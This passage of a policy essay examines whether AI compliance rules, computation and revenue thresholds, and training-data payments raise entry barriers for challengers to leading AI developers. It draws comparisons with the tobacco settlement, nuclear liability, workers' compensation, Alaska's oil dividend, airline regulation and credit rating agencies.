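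A pregnant woman in 1920 could not judge a midwife's skill as easily as a homeowner can judge a painter's work, and a midwife's mistake could kill her. Dangerous AI capabilities are more like the midwife's case. Many of the people at risk would also never have bought the model, so what customers are willing to pay would not reflect their safety. A study like Kleiner and Soltas's would therefore undercount the benefits of an AI license that worked. It would also find no benefit if the tests missed the dangerous models, in which case the license would have reduced competition without improving safety.

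### Rules that opened markets

Regulation can also help newcomers. Until 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies had to give up its toll-free number. Brian Viard found that as the date for portable numbers approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts with toll-free service, relative to those without it.

More recently, many governments have adopted open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other financial companies. Tania Babina and colleagues found that venture funding for financial technology start-ups rose after such policies began. Governments may be more likely to adopt open banking where these start-ups are already popular, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Still, the increase contrasts with the fall in venture funding after the GDPR.

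A 1956 antitrust settlement required the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies then produced more inventions that built on Bell's, but only outside telephone equipment. Bell still controlled that market, so free patents were of little use to companies that could not sell to the main customer. A rule that gave AI start-ups access to a leading model might similarly fail if the start-ups still could not get enough chips.

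These rules all put their main burden on existing firms, which the compliance regimes that developers have proposed would not do.

### From thousands of entrants to a handful

Researchers could detect the effects of GDPR because thousands of start-ups raise money each year. If one new company a year reached the frontier of AI, a rule that cut entry by 26 percent would reduce the expected number over five years from 5 to 3.7, a drop nobody could distinguish from chance. A natural experiment on frontier entry might therefore show no clear effect even if the rule did serious damage.

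The size of the investment also changes which effects matter. Thomas argued that a compliance bill large enough to stop an app or a small start-up is minor next to the cost of training a frontier model. A bigger budget does less to reassure investors who hesitate while the rules are unclear, or cautious customers who prefer a supplier they know. A month's delay can also make a newcomer lose its lead, however much money it has raised.

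## Cost estimates: what AI rules and data payments add to the price of entry

People arguing about the cost of AI rules often cite an overhead of 17 percent and a cost of up to €400,000 per system. Both figures concern the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and come from a single 2021 study. Neither covers the cost of training a frontier model.

### Where 17 percent and €400,000 come from

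The Act puts many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated what five planned requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy would cost for a single system. The estimate included 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, or about €11,000, plus €12,800 for a fifth of a staff post, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for extra data. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the assumed €170,000 value of a typical system.

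The percentage depends a lot on that assumed value. If the work stayed the same, the cost would be 1.7 percent of the value of a €1.7 million system and 59 percent of the value of a €50,000 one. A more valuable system probably needs more work, but is unlikely to need ten times as much. For a small company, the cost in euros is more useful than the percentage.

Renda and colleagues also expected companies to do some of this work anyway, which lowered the figure to €18,629, or 11 percent. They assumed that only one system in ten would be high-risk, so the cost would be about 1.1 percent of all European spending on AI.

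Mueller made neither adjustment in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The €31 billion can be reconstructed as 17.2 percent of €182 billion, the sum of the study's higher forecasts of European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. With both adjustments, the study's own total for the same years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion including certification. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had "grossly" exaggerated.

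The lower total may be too low, though. Renda and colleagues call €29,277 an annual cost but seem to count it only in the year somebody buys the system. Experts at their workshop also thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists.

The €400,000 figure comes from a health software expert at Philips, who described what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one medical device to market if it had no quality management system (documented procedures that an outside body audits). Setting up the system and getting the first product through would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. The problem is that Mueller presented the top of this range as what a typical small or medium-sized business could face. An EU official told Tech Monitor that it was the maximum for a company starting from scratch.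 CEPS complained that Mueller had probably just added two numbers together, but the study adds them too. For a company that already has a quality system, the study's figures imply a first-year cost of €189,150 to €246,200.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it misleading to count the quality system at all, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That may be true of medical device makers, but it seems less likely for a five-person start-up that sells hiring software, and the study predicted that small firms would lack such systems more often.

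Researchers have continued to cite both figures since the correction. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) repeat them in *Red Teaming AI Policy* as estimates of what the Act will cost. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, put the cost of compliance at up to 17 percent "of the total expense of an AI system", and the source they cite appears to be CEPS's correction.

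The study's estimates by company size support the critics better than either headline number does. Renda and colleagues assumed that about half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system, and all of the annual upkeep, is fixed regardless of company size. By their formula, a company with ten employees and no quality system would pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, or at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 per employee at a company with 100. They concluded that the one-off expense "may deter new entrants" but would matter less to companies that had already invested. They did not estimate the cost of legal advice or of the delay while a company waits for its certificate.

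In the market for high-risk applications, this gives some support to claim 3, that rivals become less able to enter. The affected companies are mostly customers of the dominant developers, or alternatives to them that run on open-weight models.

### Newer estimates and a later deadline

Intellera (2022) estimated the cost for a small or medium-sized provider at €301,200, or 1.3 percent of revenue, falling to €229,444 with help from public innovation hubs. The percentage implies revenue of about €23 million. For a start-up with €2 million in revenue, €301,200 would be 15 percent. Another of Intellera's scenarios gives 17.3 percent, but this is a share of revenue and is unrelated to the older 17 percent figure.

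*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* argues that official estimates of compliance costs are too low. Its author asked three chatbots to estimate costs as if they were compliance officers at companies subject to a California privacy rule and a federal reporting rule, and they predicted much higher costs than the government had. A chatbot's prediction is weak evidence of what a company will spend, but officials who want a rule do have a reason to underestimate its cost.

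The EU has since given companies more time to comply. In June 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced final approval of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Korean news article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports that the new deadlines are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It still puts the burden at about €29,300 per system per year, an estimate that is five years old and predates the amendments.

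ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says that the amendments also simplify the duties of smaller organizations, which would reduce their fixed costs. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". Delay also affects competition, because the original Act largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers changed the design significantly. If that cut-off moves with the deadline, companies that launch by late 2027 avoid a cost that later competitors must pay. In the cement industry, stricter rules for new plants similarly benefited the owners of old ones.

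### Who is above the thresholds

Lawmakers have tried harder to exempt small companies from the separate rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It adds heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

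The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places several more duties on developers that meet the second test. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, explain how far outsiders took part in them, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

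New York's RAISE Act would originally have covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, but legislators then adopted California's $500 million threshold. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers. Enforcement of New York's law starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Unlike California, New York also charges large frontier developers for the office that oversees them, using a formula to set each developer's share, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The $500 million threshold could spread, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts and expects a possible federal bill to borrow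 from them.

The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. Developers whose models exceed it must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report incidents.

Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

| Rule | Computation | Revenue | Developers probably above the line in 2026 |
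|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | 10^26 | No test | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI; possibly others that do not disclose their computation |
| SB 53, full duties | 10^26 | $500 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| RAISE Act, full duties | 10^26 | $500 million | The same, if they operate in New York |
| EU, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | No test | The same, plus Mistral and probably some Chinese developers |

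Alibaba, Microsoft and Amazon earn far more than $500 million, so whether they are covered depends only on computation. Mistral, the French developer, is the clearest example of a challenger treated differently under the two systems. Outside estimates put the computation used to train its Large 2 model at about twice the European threshold, but its 2025 revenue appears to have been well under $500 million.

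DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, falls below both the European and American thresholds. It was the basis for R1, the DeepSeek model that alarmed American investors a month later. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments and uses 37 billion parameters to process each one. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

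More models will cross both thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. If nobody raises the thresholds, the European rules will cover many developers far behind the frontier by then. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates so that they keep applying to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier.

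The revenue test protects challengers but leaves a safety gap. A start-up that raised $2 billion and trained an extremely capable model before selling anything would have to give California only the basic report and incident notices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges the general difficulty that most risks increase gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

### A $20 million bill at three companies

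Suppose full compliance costs $20 million a year for a company of any size. The largest of three companies earns $68 billion a year, which is four times what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 ($17 billion). The other two earn $600 million and $50 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | No threshold | $500 million threshold | Gradual phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
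| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the rule would be ruinous for the smallest company and trivial for the largest. The threshold protects the smallest company but shifts the burden to mid-sized ones. A company with revenue of $500 million pays nothing, while one that earns a dollar more pays $20 million, or 4 percent of its revenue. If a company has a 20 percent profit margin before the payment, crossing the threshold means it needs $600 million in revenue to make the same profit it made at $500 million.

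A company might respond by slowing down or rearranging its business. Yew and colleagues recall that Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 so that it would count as a light truck under environmental rules. California blocks one obvious workaround by counting affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the rules by keeping its revenue in a sister company.

The jump matters less to a company that grows very fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. A challenger that grew at that rate would go from $500 million to $6 billion in annual revenue, and $20 million would be 0.3 percent of that. The jump would matter more to companies that grow slowly and stay near $500 million for years, but they are not the most likely to displace OpenAI. The last column of the table removes the jump by charging 4 percent of revenue above $500 million until the full $20 million is due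 at $1 billion. A legislature can't phase in a safety plan as smoothly as a tax, but it could phase in audits or fees.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated a cost much lower than $20 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated €644,000 for internal tests, €410,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It put the total, €1.4 million, at 0.07 percent of the investment in the model. For a model a hundredth of the size, the share was 1.34 percent.

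The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used a draft of the Act, not the final text. Its percentages are also small because it divided compliance costs by a total that included the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, about €1.9 billion for the largest model, although a developer can reuse the chips for the next model. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the Californian bill, puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations in the high tens of millions of dollars. The same €1.4 million compliance cost would be about 2 percent of $80 million. That is still small, and compliance costs would have to be more than ten times higher to reach $20 million.

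The penalties also suggest that $20 million a year is a high estimate for the American laws. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that cared only about money would not spend $20 million a year to avoid fines of that size. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so the law adds little to their costs, while a newcomer that crosses the law's threshold has to set up everything it requires.

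### Beside the cost of computing power

A frontier developer's other expenses are much larger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that hardware accounts for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for a quarter to a half. It puts training programs for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, though some of these figures come from a consultancy. A $20 million bill would be about 7 percent of a $300 million program and 1 percent of a $2 billion one. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good engineer, the same sum would pay 20 engineers for a year.

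The cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a fixed compliance bill is a shrinking share of what the leading developers spend on training. For developers who follow them, it is a growing share. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. The $20 million compliance bill would grow from a fifth of the training cost to more than the whole of it. A threshold based on computation helps followers, because those that need less computation may fall below it.

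Actual entry fits this pattern. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had trained a model above 10^26 operations. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leaders. The cost of using a given level of ability has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. Epoch AI reported in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Customers who need only last year's best performance have plenty of suppliers to choose from.

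This evidence suggests that money for chips and engineers has been a far higher barrier than compliance. It doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because most of these companies entered before the rules applied. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is not yet in force. The successful entrants also had unusual sources of money, such as Musk's fortune, a Chinese hedge fund for DeepSeek, and Alibaba's retail business. On these numbers, the direct cost of the frontier laws is too small to entrench anyone. Rules could more plausibly do so through delay, uncertainty and control over the standards.

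### Paying for training data

Copyright law can cost a developer much more, and it has no revenue threshold. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered nearly half a million books at roughly $3,000 each. It exceeded Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of that year, which was $1.4 billion, though a year later the company earned as much in about eight days.

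Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would equal 30 years of sales for a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million. Under Judge William Alsup's ruling in the case, however, a start-up could avoid such a payment by acquiring its books lawfully. Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, and that keeping a library of pirated copies, as Anthropic had done, was not. If a newcomer can buy and scan a used book for $30, half a million books would cost $15 million, or 1 percent of the settlement.

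Other judges may read the law differently from Alsup. Two days after his decision, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. If courts take that view, developers would need licenses, and existing deals suggest the price. Press reports valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, Google's with Reddit at about $60 million a year, and Amazon's with the *New York Times* at $20 million to $25 million a year. A developer that bought all three licenses would pay roughly $130 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the company with $68 billion in revenue, 22 percent for the one with $600 million, and 260 percent for the one with $50 million.

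A small developer would probably negotiate a lower price, and nobody has shown that a good model needs these sources. Some of the money pays for the right to show current news to users rather than for training data.

Defenders of the payments say that writing is an input like electricity, which small companies have to pay for, and that a developer that can't afford writing has no right to take it from authors. They can also cite Stigler, who defined a barrier to entry as a cost that newcomers bear and existing firms do not. If every developer pays the same for a book, the payment compensates the author without protecting existing developers from new competitors.

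But developers have not all paid the same for data. The leading developers gathered much of theirs when websites did little to stop them, while a newcomer today finds many sites closed to its software or open only for a fee. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained. The leaders can also use their own models to generate new training data, and their terms of service forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. By Stigler's test these are barriers to entry, although the licenses cause only some of them.

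Lawsuits may keep out more newcomers than license fees do. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that offered AI for legal research, closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of defending itself against Thomson Reuters, which accused it of copying material from the Westlaw database. Ross lost the first important ruling four years after closing. Because it competed directly with Thomson Reuters, the case better shows how a copyright owner can use litigation against a rival than what a novelist would do. Still, the legal bills alone would put most start-ups out of business, while Anthropic could survive a mistake that cost $1.5 billion.

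Large publishers and platforms are also much more likely to be paid than freelance illustrators or small bloggers, because they can negotiate licenses and have the lawyers to sue, which gives developers good reason to settle with them. If these deals satisfy the best-organized opponents, the pressure for a law that pays everyone may fade, and developers would have made a legitimacy bargain with publishers instead of voters.

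A royalty set as a share of revenue would avoid much of the conflict between paying creators and admitting newcomers. At 1 percent, the largest of the three companies would owe $680 million a year, the middle one $6 million and the smallest $500,000. The largest company alone would pay creators five times what the three licenses cost, and the smallest would pay less than the salary of one good engineer. Deciding who gets what share would be hard, and a Chinese developer that publishes its model free of charge would owe little because it would have little revenue. That developer would have a cost advantage under ordinary licensing too, since American courts can't easily make it pay.

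## Historical cases: industries that paid for a settlement or funded their regulator

Anthropic's settlement with authors was a single payment for books it had already copied. In a 1998 settlement, by contrast, the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay the states for every pack they sold from then on, with no end date, and the states agreed to pass laws that would charge other cigarette makers too. These terms are close to what critics of the AI companies fear, but small cigarette makers did better than the terms suggested.

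### The tobacco settlement

More than 40 states sued the cigarette makers, largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The main defendants were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, which together sold about 97 percent of American cigarettes. They settled separately with four states and then, in November 1998, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46.

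The tobacco companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and much of their sponsorship, accepted limits on lobbying, and closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (1998), published by the Idaho Attorney General, set their main annual payment at $4.5 billion in 2000, rising to $9 billion from 2018, before adjustments for inflation and falling sales. In return, the states dropped their suits and gave up similar future claims.

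Each company pays in proportion to the cigarettes it ships, so the payments work like a tax. The economist Jeremy Bulow, a former director of the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, put the tax at about 35 cents a pack in a speech to antitrust lawyers. The charge on each pack raised all four companies' costs at once, so they could raise prices together, whereas a fixed sum for past harm would have given them no reason to raise prices.

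Cigarette manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after the 1998 tobacco settlement, the largest increase ever, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. FTC figures show that sales fell by 10.3 percent between 1998 and 1999 and then rose by 0.5 percent in 2000.

In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) analyzed an earlier version of the settlement, which the companies negotiated in 1997. They estimated that its taxes would bring the government about $13 billion a year but cost the companies only about $1 billion, mainly in lost profit on cigarettes they no longer sold. Smokers would pay most of the tax through higher prices. Klemperer and Bulow called the 1998 agreement "equally flawed". By their account, the states received real money, but the companies gave up much less than the headline figures.

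Smokers' loss was partly intentional, since the states wanted people to smoke less. The settlement also paid for "truth", an anti-smoking campaign for young people. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* found the campaign good value but criticized the states for spending far too little on prevention themselves. By contrast, if a settlement made AI models more expensive, most customers would simply be worse off.

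### Charging the companies outside

The agreement bound only the companies that signed it. A small manufacturer that stayed out would have gained a cost advantage of 35 cents a pack over Philip Morris, so the drafters offered small companies a reward for joining and made staying out expensive.

A company that joined the tobacco settlement within about three months pays nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share or 125 percent of its 1997 share, whichever is larger. Liggett, the largest of these companies, sold 322 million packs in 1997, so it could sell about 400 million without paying. If it raised its prices by 35 cents a pack along with the rest of the industry, it would collect an extra $140 million a year. Bulow reports that Liggett also threatened to stay out and flood the market with cheap cigarettes, until Philip Morris paid it $300 million for three declining brands with annual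 sales of $40 million.

Bulow thought this exemption would weaken competition even though it favored small companies. A company that pays nothing up to a fixed quota and the full charge above it has good reason to grow to the quota and then stop. The Big Four could therefore raise prices without fearing that the small companies would take much more of the market.

Each state was to pass an escrow law for companies that did not join. The law makes these manufacturers deposit a sum for every cigarette they sell in the state, as security against future lawsuits. They earn interest on the money but can't recover most of it for 25 years. Under the contract, the law is meant to be one that "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" of the companies that signed.

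The settling states had strong financial reasons to pass and enforce escrow laws, and all of them passed one. If the companies that signed the settlement lose more than 2 percentage points of market share to companies that didn't, they may reduce their payments by 3 percent for each additional point lost, if the settlement was a significant cause. In 2003 they lost 5.9 additional points, so the potential reduction was 17.8 percent, or $1.15 billion, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023). A state that enforces its escrow law avoids the reduction, but its share of the reduction shifts to the states that don't. If only one state failed to enforce the law, it could lose its entire payment for the year. North Dakota's attorney general warned legislators in 1999 that without the law the state's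 payments could "go down to zero" (North Dakota Legislature).

A state that disliked the arrangement also had little choice but to join. Bulow pointed out that its smokers would pay the higher national price either way, and only states that joined received the money.

### Small makers grew anyway

Bulow expected the escrow laws to drive outsiders out of business, but at first the opposite happened. By 2003 more than 120 producers were selling cigarettes in the United States, and discount brands cost over $1 a pack less than premium ones (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Gordon, in *States tackle deep discount cigarettes*, reported that a carton cost about $13 for a cheap brand and $23 for Marlboros.

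Part of the explanation is a refund that the drafters had apparently not thought through. A manufacturer could reclaim the part of its deposit in a state that exceeded that state's share of the national settlement. New York's share was 12.76 percent, so a company that sold only there could recover 87.24 percent of its deposit, while a company that sold the same number of cigarettes across the whole country recovered nothing. Small makers concentrated on a few states and paid very little.

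Gordon reported that settlement payments to the states had fallen to 85 percent of projections in 2001 and 81 percent in 2002, partly because of the cheap brands. In 2003 New York and other states changed their laws so that a company that had not signed the settlement could reclaim only the part of its deposit that exceeded what it would have paid as a signer. Many states also refused tax stamps to manufacturers that had not made their deposits, which let the state seize their cigarettes.

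| Share of US cigarette sales | 1999 | 2003 | 2007 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four original signers | 93.6% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Companies that joined later | 2.5% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Companies outside | 3.8% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 9.8% |

In these NAAG figures, the companies outside the settlement grew quickly until 2003 and then lost market share, as one would expect if the amendments worked. But General Tobacco, a large outsider, joined the settlement in 2004, which moved its sales from the bottom row to the middle one. Combining the two lower rows removes the effect of that move. Their combined share rose from 6 percent of the market to 16 percent in four years, and was 16 percent again in 2017. The amendments plausibly explain the long pause in growth, although cheap brands might have stopped gaining customers anyway.

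Cigarette importers challenged New York's laws, arguing that they created a cartel. In *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a trial judge's finding that companies outside the settlement had "prospered". In 2007 the outsiders deposited $5.02 a carton, slightly less than the $5.31 the original signers paid. Companies that had joined early paid only $2.63 on average because of their exemption. By this measure the settlement favored small companies that already existed in 1998 the most, which fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

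The Cato Institute disputes that the tobacco giants now face intense competition, and argues that the settlement "cartelized" the industry and blocked new entrants. It objects that no state had sued the companies outside the settlement, some of which did not exist when the others signed. In the West Virginia Record's *Little tobacco companies' growth could trigger settlement reduction*, a representative of S & M Brands, a small manufacturer, said the signers had raised prices so far that without protection they would have lost 60 to 70 percent of the market. That is an interested party's guess, but the logic is sound, because the high prices made room for newcomers and the escrow laws then limited how cheaply those newcomers could sell.

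Whether the settlement entrenched the Big Four depends on what we compare it with. Their combined share was about 97 percent in both 1990 and 1997, so they lost more market share after the settlement than before it. But they would probably have lost much more if the states had settled without escrow laws. *Mapping of US tobacco industry* uses different data and puts the five largest companies' share of cigarette sales at 95 percent in 2022, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

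Bulow's alternative would have raised nearly the same money with less harm to competition. The companies would have paid $2.4 billion in damages and agreed not to oppose a 35-cent increase in each state's cigarette tax. Every manufacturer would have paid the tax on every pack, with no quotas or refunds. The settlement harmed competition by tying payments to which companies had signed and how much they had sold before, and an AI levy designed the same way would do the same.

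The settlement ended the states' lawsuits, but the federal government sued the companies in 1999 and won. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris supported that law. Its competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising make it hard to take customers from the leading brand.

### Nuclear accidents

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with harm that had not yet happened. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them, so Congress capped their liability and, in exchange, required them to guarantee that money would be available to pay claims. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners now buy $500 million of private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared pool after a serious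 accident, which brings the total to more than $16 billion.

Reactor owners would pay most of the pool's money only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that they would pay at most $24.7 million a year for each of 95 reactors, or about $2.3 billion a year in total, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the industry would cover about a sixth, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, though not all of that is compensation.

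Nobody knows whether the public got a good deal, because no American accident has exhausted the private insurance (Congressional Research Service). The liability cap covered new plants on the same terms as old ones. Utilities ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978, according to a presentation by Ellis, a former head of the industry's safety institute. The act gave nuclear power an advantage over other sources of electricity, whose owners had no such cap, but it did not protect nuclear companies from each other.

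The pool most resembles a displacement fund that AI developers would pay into only after people lost their jobs. Such a fund would cost them little until then, but they would have to pay when they might be in financial trouble themselves.

### Injured workers

Before the 1910s, an injured American worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer had been negligent. Most received little or nothing, but a few won large awards that employers could not predict. Workers' compensation replaced these suits with fixed benefits of up to about two-thirds of lost wages (Fishback). Workers no longer had to prove fault, and in return they gave up the right to sue for more.

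Workers' compensation is a legitimacy bargain that most people regard as a success. Kantor and Fishback report that 42 of the 48 states adopted it within a decade. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* (Fishback and Kantor 1998) finds that workers, employers and insurers all expected to gain. Employers paid the families of accident victims one and a half to three times as much as before. They accepted this because their costs became predictable and because they could recover part of the expense by paying lower wages. Workers therefore paid for some of their own insurance, but many would have found it worth the price.

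The political fight over the size of the benefits continued. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* found that employers in dangerous industries held benefits down, while unions and the commissions that ran the system pushed them up. Because the commissions were permanent, workers could return every few years and ask for more, whereas citizens who receive a one-time gift of shares have no such body to apply to.

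The effect on safety was mixed, because a fixed payment for harm reduces the harm only if the payer can prevent it cheaply. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence suits with workers' compensation, but Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Factory owners could save money on claims by putting guards on machines. Mine owners found it hard to supervise men working alone underground, and miners, who were paid by the ton, had less to lose from taking risks once they were better insured.

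The law imposed the same duties on new companies as on old ones. It had no list of signatories and did not exempt employers for having been in business on a particular date.

### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to put at least 25 percent of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund (Lester, 2025, *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*). Every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would work in a similar way, but Alaska's money came from charging for oil on land the state owned, not from donations by the oil companies.

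Still, the fund allows a rough test of claim 2, that resistance to firms falls when the public gets money. Alaska's oil politics were contentious, which is not what we would expect if dividends made voters grateful to oil companies. The state changed its oil taxes seven times in 14 years, according to the oil industry's own association (Alaska Business' *AOGA Comments on Latest Oil Tax Ballot Measure*). When voters decided in 2014 whether to repeal a tax cut for the industry, oil interests outspent their opponents 25 to 1 (Inside Climate News' *Alaska's Financial Future at Center of Battle Over Oil Tax*) and won with only about 53 percent of the vote. They would not have needed to spend so much if they could have relied on public gratitude.

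In 2016 the governor halved the dividend, which had seemed politically untouchable. In the Anchorage Daily News' *Ballot Measure 1 is complex, and so are Alaskans' views* (2020), the historian Stephen Haycox said that smaller dividends and budget deficits had made it harder for the industry to argue against another tax increase. If so, the dividend had been earning the industry some goodwill. But voters rejected the increase in November 2020 by about 58 to 42, a wider margin than in the vote before the dividend was cut. Oil prices had collapsed between the two votes, so comparing them tells us little about the dividend's effect.

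Alaskans had another reason to protect the oil industry, because it provided about 90 percent of the state's revenue and they paid no state income or sales tax. Not paying income tax could save a person more than a typical dividend was worth. But voters defended the dividend itself most consistently. Johnston (2026) describes a state that constantly struggles with budget deficits despite having an $86.8 billion fund, and summarizes a forum at which four of five speakers thought the dividend had distorted the state's finances.

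### Airlines and rating agencies

In the 1930s, American airlines were losing money and underbidding one another for mail contracts. They asked for federal regulation and got it in 1938. The Civil Aeronautics Board took control of routes and fares, and the 16 existing trunk airlines (FindLaw (1998)) kept the routes they already flew.

The law did not ban new airlines, but *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, from Yesterday's Airlines, explains that applicants had to show a proven ability to provide the service, which no new airline could have. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from companies to enter scheduled service and granted none. Mergers reduced the original 16 airlines to about ten by 1978.

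Passengers paid higher fares as a result. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control and charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines on routes of similar length. One of them, Southwest, became one of the four largest American airlines after Congress abolished the controls in 1978. Keeping Southwest out had not been necessary for safety, since a separate agency had taken over safety regulation in 1958 and the accident rate continued to fall after deregulation.

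The credit rating agencies received similar protection without asking for a bargain of this kind. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so it had to specify whose ratings counted. It recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then adopted the same list, so bond buyers often had little use for a rating from anyone else.

The SEC (2007) explains that an agency could join the list only if the main users of ratings already considered it credible. A new agency could hardly earn that credibility while its ratings had no official value. White argues in *Good Intentions Gone Awry* that the SEC thereby shielded the existing agencies and kept out new methods of judging risk. The SEC admitted four more agencies by 1992, but mergers absorbed all of them, and by 2000 the list was back to three. White also complained in a letter to the SEC that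 it had no regular way of checking whether listed agencies still deserved their place. Listed agencies issued the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 crisis.

Congress replaced the informal process with open registration, which began in 2007. About ten agencies are now on the list, but the original three still issue over 90 percent of ratings. Perhaps 30 years of protection gave them a lasting advantage that repealing the rule could not easily remove. Investors may also prefer familiar names with or without a list, as websites preferred Google when the GDPR took effect.

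### FINRA's shrinking membership

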